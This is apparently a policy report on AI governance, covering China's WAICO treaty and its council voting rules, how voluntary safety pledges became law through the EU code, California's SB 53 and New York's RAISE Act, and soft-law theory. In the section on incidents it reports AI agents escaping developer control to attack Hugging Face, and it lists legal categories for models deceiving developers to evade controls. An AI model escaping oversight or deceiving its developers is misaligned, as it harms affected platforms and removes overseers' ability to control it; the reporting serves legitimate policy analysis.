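China was the first to act, when the Standing Committee of its legislature voted to ratify the treaty on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government announced on 18 November that it had accepted the Agreement. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and some states use it when the cabinet can approve a treaty without a vote in parliament. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify the Chinese government.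 Notification is needed because a state's domestic decision does not bind it towards other states until it has told them. After China and Russia, the treaty needs one more ratification.

Three is a very low number for a body that calls itself a world organisation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35. Magliveras thinks the drafters wanted an early start, and warns that WAICO's future will be in doubt if other countries are slow to follow. On 9 November Guo was still talking about preparatory work and getting the organisation running.

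### What the Agreement contains

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a way that centres on people, and to make it available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI's development
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI technologies and services
- to address AI's risks collectively, and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

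Article 3 turns these purposes into six functions. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, so that, for instance, a health ministry in Zambia looking for software to read X-rays could find a supplier in Shanghai. It is also to:

- help countries build up their AI skills
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source software
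- support the United Nations' work on AI governance
- cooperate with other international organisations

Three of the four purposes have obvious matching functions. No function is dedicated to the fourth, on risk, so any safety work would have to come under the coordination of rules and standards.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. The line between civilian and military AI will be hard to draw, because a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can also find them for an army's hackers. WAICO could presumably discuss the danger to the bank but not the army's use of the model.

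Articles 5 and 6 set up a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. At its yearly plenary session, the Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no further details of the chairperson's powers, which the Council will presumably settle in its rules of procedure. SESEC notes that the Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Agreement itself creates no scientific committee or inspectorate.

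Article 9 provides for several sources of funding, including yearly contributions from members. The Council adopts the scale for these contributions, based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. Each postal class is worth a certain number of units, and the poorest countries have a class of their own. If China were in a class worth 40 units and Lesotho in one worth half a unit, China would pay 80 times as much. The Council may also take members' level of development into account. Magliveras could not see why the drafters had chosen the postal model.

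WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. Outside money needs the Council's approval and must not distort the organisation's purposes. These conditions matter because the companies that stand to gain most from a platform that matches buyers and sellers of AI are also likely donors. With the Council's consent, an AI developer could help fund the body that coordinates the standards for its products.

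Article 10 opens membership to all states without further criteria, but the Council approves applications. Article 17 allows a member to leave with at least a year's written notice. A departing member must still pay what it owes.

### Duties to the organisation

Once the treaty is in force, members will have legal duties, nearly all of which concern the running of WAICO. A member must pay its contributions, give notice before it leaves and settle its debts.

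The articles that Magliveras describes have little to do with safety. For example, China would break one by failing to pay its yearly contribution, but it would not break any if a Chinese developer published the weights of an untested model that turned out to give serious help with biological weapons.

Article 2 makes addressing AI's risks "collectively" a purpose of the organisation. Lawyers use a treaty's purposes to interpret its other articles, but a purpose seldom creates a duty by itself. Even if this one did, a government could meet the duty by doing something as minor as attending a workshop.

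In this respect WAICO is the opposite of the Seoul pledge, which contains fairly specific promises about dangerous models but has no legal force.

### How a vote would work

The Agreement says little about what members must do, so much depends on how the Council makes later decisions. Under Article 7, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it votes, and a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of all members.

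If all 29 original signatories have ratified, at least 20 members must attend, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. If only 20 attend and all of them vote, 14 votes are enough to pass a decision, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all members attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
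| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that everyone who attends also votes. Two-thirds of two-thirds is four-ninths, so in a large organisation slightly less than half of the members can pass a decision when attendance is poor.

Magliveras calculates lower figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three. Both are one too low unless a member abstains. The UN General Assembly does not count abstaining members as voting, and the WAICO Council may well do the same. If one of the 20 members present abstained, 13 of the remaining 19 votes would then be enough. Similarly, if only two of three members met, they would have to agree unless one abstained, in which case the other could decide alone.

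WAICO may begin with only three members. If these were China, Russia and a third country, China and Russia could form a quorum without the third, or outvote it if it attended. Magliveras fears that such a body would in effect be a bilateral arrangement. Their control would matter more at the start because the first sessions will probably adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions. Countries that ratify later would inherit these and would need a consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them. However, China has a reason to be patient, since it wants a large membership and rules written by two governments would deter others from joining.

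In a full Council, China would find it harder to get its way by voting. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large contributors. With 38 members, any 13 could defeat a proposal by voting against it or prevent a session by staying away. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters in Shanghai, paying a large share of the budget and supplying much of the technology that members want.

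### Could WAICO write binding rules?

Magliveras argues that if WAICO produced rules, they could take the form of legally binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. WAICO will have a permanent staff and a Council that can decide by vote. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but neither can make binding law, and nobody there is drafting a treaty. If WAICO did produce binding rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its discussions.

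The weak point is the Council's authority. An international organisation has only the powers its members have given it. The Council can settle WAICO's own budget by a two-thirds vote, but it would need an article that lets it impose rules on members before it could require 38 governments to regulate their developers. Magliveras does not cite one. Article 3 uses the verbs "align", "coordinate" and "promote", which suit a forum better than a body that makes binding rules.

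A more ambitious design appeared eight days after the signing. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues that AI crosses borders too easily for national laws to control it. Developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, while companies that work in several countries face conflicting ones. Huang proposes modelling WAICO partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material. The article starts from Li's proposal of 2025 and describes what WAICO should be rather than what the treaty says.

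| | Huang's proposal | The Agreement, as Magliveras and SESEC describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Binding for high-risk AI, including rules on testing | Members coordinate rules and technical standards |
| Checks | Monitoring of compliance and reporting of incidents | None |
| Testing of frontier models | A dedicated facility | None, though the Council can create subsidiary bodies |
| Voice for outsiders | A council of affected communities, developers and states | Observer status for other states and intergovernmental organisations |
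| Help for poorer countries | A technology fund and a shared pool of computing power | Training, and a platform for supply and demand |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Huang acknowledges that states struggle to agree, noting that the IAEA's statute took years to conclude and that the agency's members often reach deadlock. Huang therefore suggests starting with a general treaty and adding protocols, which are further treaties on particular subjects. The Agreement could serve as the general treaty. But a protocol would bind only the states that consented to it, so a government that disliked a rule on testing could decline that protocol and stay in WAICO.

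The International Civil Aviation Organization, another of Huang's models, looks easier to copy. It sets standards for flying, and a country that departs from one has to notify the organisation. Huang credits this simple requirement, which makes every exception visible to other governments, with near-universal adoption of the standards. National law can also make technical standards binding, as it has with recommendations from the International Telecommunication Union. For example, a WAICO working group could write a standard for tracing what AI agents have done, and members could then require it of any agent that a ministry buys. The standard would bind suppliers in those countries even though WAICO had only recommended it.

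Vladimir Norov heads a Central Asian AI association and used to run the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia. In Xinhua's *Создание Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области искусственного интеллекта является исторической вехой* (2026), he said that WAICO's purpose was to turn political declarations into practical cooperation on standards, safety and skills. He expects countries to adopt compatible technical standards and recognise one another's risk assessments. China's 2025 action plan had already called for mutual recognition, but it had no organisation to carry it out. WAICO could fill that role, although the Agreement does not require its members to accept anyone's assessments.

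### A development and trade body?

The other reading is that WAICO exists to spread AI, much of it Chinese, among developing countries. Its own priorities support this reading. SESEC lists three, none of which is safety: building up members' capacity, matching supply with demand, and helping the United Nations play a larger role. In explaining the ratification in November, Guo promised practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries and did not mention any dangers of AI.

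Chinese officials would not regard this as a criticism. They argue that developing countries have been left out of both the technology and the decisions about it. Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), criticized AI governance as fragmented and behind the technology, and presented China's ratification in under four months as proof that the country meant to act. At the conference, Guterres made a similar point about representation, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

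SESEC is more cautious. It compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and notes that most members have limited technical abilities. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai, buys its models through the WAICO platform and has few engineers to send to standards meetings may end up following Chinese standards without having voted for them. SESEC leaves open whether this will happen. Members can buy from elsewhere, and some, such as Brazil and Indonesia, are large enough to bargain.

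Another theory, which Magliveras mentions, is that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran belong to both. But India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are in BRICS and not on the list of 37. India's absence is the most significant because India hosted the New Delhi summit, which had much the same themes of access and development. It seems to share WAICO's aims but not to want to pursue them in an organisation based in Shanghai.

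Training and trade need not come at the expense of safety. A WAICO programme that taught officials to test models, and gave them the computers to do it, would help countries such as Kenya take a larger part in joint tests like those the safety institutes run. The Agreement allows such a programme but does not require it.

### What the members want from it

Few governments have explained in detail why they signed, and most of what they have said comes through state media. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan had sent its minister for AI to sign the treaty, which suggests that it takes AI seriously at home.

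Norov's hopes for Central Asia are more practical. He would like the region, which depends on scarce water and is vulnerable to climate change, to pilot China's MAZU weather-warning system. Russia presents the subject as diplomacy. Kazakov recalled foreign ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova saying that AI would be another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

Belarus's publicity for WAICO put safety first. *Development under control*, published by the state outlet SB News, called the organization a step towards "fair controlling AI for human safety". If the Belarusian government means this, it could use the first Council session to propose a working group on severe risks, which the Agreement allows the Council to create.

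Nearly all the frontier developers in the 37 countries are Chinese, so a WAICO standard on testing powerful models would apply mainly to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and their Chinese competitors. The other members, as customers, would have some reason to ask for such a standard. But China would have to accept it and enforce it at home, which it could do without WAICO. The standard would not affect American developers unless they wanted to sell to countries that made compliance a condition of purchase.

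## How voluntary promises have passed into law

American developers already face some binding safety rules, which come from the European Union and American states, not from a treaty. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as sixteen companies had promised to do in Seoul. New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. The Seoul pledge probably helped indirectly to bring about these requirements, but the American laws leave out its boldest part, the promise to abandon a dangerous model.

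### How a pledge can become a duty

A non-binding promise can become law in two steps. First, companies adopt a practice because they or their competitors have pledged to. Then a legislature makes the practice compulsory for every company above a certain size. The pledge makes the law easier to pass, because a company that already publishes a safety framework will struggle to argue that writing one is impossible. The company may also support the law, since its less careful competitors will have to bear the same cost.

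When California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, they wrote in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice". They added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so they made reporting mandatory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as a way of turning voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable ones.

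### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months detailing how to do this in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

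Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the AI Act either way. If a company follows the code, regulators will assume that it complies with the act. If it hasn't signed, it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta, which signed the Seoul pledge, refused to sign the code in 2025 but remained bound by all four duties.

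A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the signatory also submits a report on each model's risks and protections before putting the model on the market. Companies publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Under the Seoul pledge, by contrast, the frameworks were public, but no official was required to read them.

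The code also comes closest to the Seoul promise to stop. Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but the AI Office can question it and demand access to the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

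The Seoul companies made no promises about reporting accidents. Under the code, they must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### California's SB 53

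SB 53 requires a safety framework only from "large frontier developers". A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large one also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without a framework, although it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

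The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies protections, uses outside assessors, guards its model weights and organises itself to do these things. These requirements are similar to the commitments made in Seoul. SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses internally, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks.

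It also defines the danger more precisely than the Seoul companies did. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

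The largest change from the Seoul commitments is that a company can now be penalised for breaking its own framework. The state's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer misleads the public about whether it follows its framework. Employees who assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation if they report violations.

Legislators made the company's promises enforceable but let the company decide what to promise, including its thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, the company could raise it, as it could under the Seoul pledge, but would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

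The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that, whereas the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The lawsuit may matter more than the fine, because it could bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part, no later than the day it releases a new model. Google's disputed delay in publishing its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have violated this rule if the law had been in force and the model was above the computing threshold.

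### Incidents that California's law missed

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
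- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The first serious test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

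OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably have fallen outside California's law too, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Even when the law applies, the company reports to the state and not to the victim. The European deadlines are stricter. If the breach had happened in the EU and counted as a serious incident, OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting it would have been about twice the longest period allowed.

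Despite the gap, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incidents in November 2026, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint opens by citing the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

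No court has yet considered these allegations, but the case points to a second way a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. A company that tells the public how careful it is may have to defend that description in court, even if no law required that care. The Seoul companies made many such statements.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on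 changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced its ban on risky releases with rules modelled on California's and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

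Some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file information about their ownership. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, which could matter a great deal because a regulator can update a rule much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act, like the Seoul pledge, has no whistleblower protections.

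Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law draws heavily on the other two and has the same penalties as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire outside auditors, which the Seoul pledge left optional.

| | Seoul pledge | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
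|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 signatories | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; a framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California |
| Safety framework | Published | Given to the AI Office; summary published where useful | Published and followed | As in California |
| Report on each model | Public, no deadline | To the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Public by the day of release | As in California |
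| Serious incidents | No duty to report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Duty to stop | At the company's own threshold | If the company cannot judge the risks acceptable | Only if the company's framework says so | Only if the company's framework says so |
| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
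| Position in late 2026 | Voluntary | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The act shares the Seoul pledge's requirement to assess risks, but it doesn't make developers publish a framework, which was the pledge's most distinctive requirement.

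### The threat from Washington

Congress could override the state laws by pre-emption, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the subject for itself. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The attempts so far have become narrower:

| Date | Proposal | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
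| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | New attempt by Republican lawmakers | No enforcement of state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | No state laws specifically on developing AI models for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower pre-emption than in the June draft |
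| September 2026 | Senate draft | Federal law would override state AI laws |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports the Senate vote and the terms of the June draft. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the November attempt. Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases, describes how the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its pre-emption after seven weeks of consultation. The Senate draft reverses the trend on pre-emption, but it would also impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

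None of these had become law by late November 2026. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, released a summary of a new version, Targeted News Service reported.

Pre-emption need not return companies to voluntary promises. The 2025 moratorium would have done so, because it put almost nothing in place of the laws it suspended. But the June 2026 draft would still require large developers to publish frameworks, and would also make them hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

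### Did lawmakers take the idea from the summits?

California's legislators named no summit in SB 53, so any influence the summits had on it was indirect. The best evidence of that influence is the industry practice the legislators described in the act's findings. By the time they passed the act, twelve of the companies that made the Seoul pledge had published frameworks, about eight of them probably because of its deadline. Without the pledge, legislators would have had only three or four frameworks to cite, which they could still have called good practice but which would have been too few to describe as the practice of the industry.

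CSIS compared the Seoul commitments with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, and found that all four share a core of written safety protocols, public disclosure, risk assessment and protections. These efforts also share some experts. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley, chaired one of the groups that drafted the European safety chapter. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of another group, co-wrote a guide to carrying out SB 53. This overlap makes it likely that ideas travelled between the projects, but it doesn't show in which direction.

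There are good reasons to look for SB 53's causes outside the summits. Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and that bill would already have required developers to write a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and called for rules based on evidence about what AI can do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the veto led to an expert group whose advice shaped the narrower SB 53. The legislators cited the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in their findings. A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sources.

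The pledge came too late to cause the EU's AI Act, because the EU's governments and parliament had settled the Act's main content by December 2023, five months before Seoul. The pledge could have influenced only the code, which experts drafted afterwards. The Act requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it organises such codes, so the office could consider the summit's work.

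The influence of one law on another is much easier to prove. New York's findings, in the text published by the New York State Senate, closely follow California's. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. California would probably have passed some kind of safety law without the Seoul pledge, since it nearly had one in 2024. But after a veto, it helped that lawmakers could ask companies for something most of them were already doing.

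The laws may also fail to cover the companies that most need them. Six Seoul signatories never published a framework. Most of them are small for the industry or based outside the United States, and several probably fall below California's revenue threshold. Mistral, however, is based in the EU, where the computing threshold is ten times lower and there is no revenue test. So the American laws mainly bind companies that had already published a framework. They usefully prevent those companies from quietly abandoning it, but do little about the ones that broke their promise to publish one.

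### A treaty from outside the summits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, by contrast started with a binding text. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first binding international treaty on AI. The project is older than the summits. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces it to a committee set up in September 2019 to study whether such a treaty was feasible.

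States that join the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must follow principles such as transparency and accountability, assess risks, give people remedies when AI violates their rights, and take part in a review of members' compliance. These duties are legally binding but very general. A state would not break the convention merely because a company on its territory released a model without testing whether it could help someone develop biological weapons.

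The convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. They must apply its principles to public bodies, but for private companies they may take "other appropriate measures" instead. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators wanted to regulate only the public sector's uses of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Civil society groups warned that without enforceable rights the convention could become little more than a declaration of principles.

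The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories in October 2026. The United States and Britain signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. China did not take part. Of the 37 countries listed as signatories of WAICO's founding treaty, only Georgia has also signed the convention.

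Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards those three. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. A developer selling models in Europe will therefore notice little difference even if the convention enters into force.

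SB 53 came sixteen months after the Seoul pledge, while the convention had bound nobody seven years after its first committee began work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the convention, because its negotiators had to satisfy dozens of governments and California's legislators had to satisfy only one governor. Still, a voluntary pledge followed by a state law has so far produced more enforceable duties to publish frameworks than a treaty has.

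### Do pledges delay laws?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue instead that company promises give governments less reason to legislate, and that companies may sign them precisely to prevent legislation. Some companies do argue that promises make legislation less necessary. When the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants about a treaty in 2021, some replied that voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules, Hoxtell reports.

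Britain is the hardest case for defenders of voluntary pledges. It hosted the first summit and helped collect the Seoul pledge. The government elected two months later promised to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The United States government obtained company pledges as early as July 2023, and Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law.

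Neither case proves that the pledges caused the delay. British ministers also worried about deterring investment and falling out with Washington. Congress has struggled to pass AI laws of any kind, including on subjects that no pledge covered. California, home to many of the companies that had signed, legislated despite the pledges.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after the Seoul summit. In his veto statement he asked for better evidence, though he could have argued that the companies should have time to keep their promises. Lack of evidence is a common reason for waiting, and not always a bad one. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), says that governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law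 obliges companies to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

If frameworks supply that evidence, a pledge to publish them can speed up legislation as well as delay it. The effect probably depends on whether the pledge has a deadline that outsiders can check. After the Seoul deadline, legislators could see which companies had published a framework. They can't check a pledge like New Delhi's in the same way, because it has two general aims and no date.

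Pledges may do more to limit what a law contains than to delay it, because legislators who start from existing practice tend to stay close to it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying. The remaining provisions largely matched what the leading companies were already doing. In New York, the governor's amendments removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which went further than the companies' existing practice.

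Enforcement can also weaken the promises. While frameworks were voluntary, a company that broke an ambitious one risked only embarrassment. Now that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unconditional commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and several companies had loosened their wording before the law applied, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the incentive will remain as long as the law lets companies decide what to promise.

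Lawmakers have begun to respond to these weaknesses, mostly because of accidents, not summits. Singer and colleagues recommend better reporting of serious incidents, stronger outside evaluation, and preparation for AI that fully automates its own research and development. By early December 2026, Bonta and a state senator had gone further by introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). No group of companies had made such a pledge at a summit, so the bill's supporters won't be able to argue that it only requires what the industry already does.

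## Why governments prefer declarations, and what could replace them

The safety rules that now bind frontier developers came from legislatures. Governments at the summits could have started negotiating a treaty, as the Council of Europe did in the same years, but each time they settled for a declaration. States have made the same choice on subjects such as forests and banking, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why.

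### When states choose soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) calls an agreement hard if it creates legal obligations, states them precisely, and gives a court or another body the authority to interpret and apply them. An agreement gets softer as it loses any of these properties. By this measure, WAICO's founding treaty is only partly hard, because it binds its members but requires little of them on safety.

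Hard law makes promises more believable because a state that breaks one faces consequences. It is also difficult to make, since lawyers argue over each word of a binding text and parliaments may have to approve it. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of parties. The ten countries and the European Union that endorsed the Seoul Declaration form 55 pairs that might disagree, while the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration form 3,916. Negotiators don't bargain pair by pair, but the figures suggest why a large meeting produces cautious wording.

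Bargaining also takes longer than the few months needed for a declaration, and AI changes quickly. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to Brookings. If that continued through a three-year negotiation, the length would double between five and nine times. Agents that could complete a day's work when the talks began would be able to complete at least a month's work when they ended, and any limit based on the earlier agents would be out of date.

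Abbott and Snidal's third reason is uncertainty. A government that doesn't know how dangerous a technology will become, or which rules will work, risks binding itself to a mistake. A soft agreement lets it learn first. The fourth reason is sovereignty. States dislike giving outsiders authority over their affairs, especially over national security. Frontier models have military uses, so states would be especially reluctant to accept a treaty that let foreign inspectors examine them.

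The record of the summits doesn't support all four reasons equally. If uncertainty were the main reason, the declarations should have become firmer as governments learned more, but between 2023 and 2026 they stopped mentioning severe risks even as the evidence of those risks grew. The need for speed can't explain this either, because a vague text is not much quicker to write than one with a date in it. Sovereignty and the difficulty of bargaining explain the record better. The American government objected to international control of AI on principle, and the hosts wanted more signatures each time.

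Abbott and Snidal are fairly optimistic about soft law, which they see as sometimes a step towards hard law and sometimes a good solution in itself. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack were less optimistic in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), arguing that when powerful states disagree about who should benefit, each may promote its own soft rules to weaken the other's. There are some signs of this in AI governance. In June 2026 the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, where it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. WAICO's members signed their treaty three weeks later. At a discussion convened by Brookings that July, several participants feared that the two projects would divide the field into an American and a Chinese camp.

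### Rivals, inspectors and hosts

The rivalry makes even a simple limit on computing power hard to agree on. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If both countries froze their computing power, the United States would keep a lead of five to one, which China would be unlikely to accept. An equal ceiling would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. Either arrangement might make the world safer, but the two governments would still have to agree on which of them would accept the disadvantage.

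They would also need to detect cheating, which requires better inspections if governments expect AI to be more powerful. Suppose two countries agree to stop training models above a certain size. One of them could gain 10 units of advantage by carrying on in secret, but would lose 40 if the other found out and resumed training too. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%, so even mediocre inspections could deter it. Now suppose a government believes the next model would give it a decisive military lead, worth 400 units. Inspections would then have to catch more than 90% of violations to deter cheating.

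Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, because they use enormous amounts of electricity. It is harder to tell what the computers are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. A finished model is also hard to track, since its weights fit on a few portable disks. An inspector who looked closely enough to resolve these problems might also learn a company's most valuable secrets. Researchers are working on ways to check computing use without exposing those secrets, but no government has yet accepted such checks as part of an international agreement.

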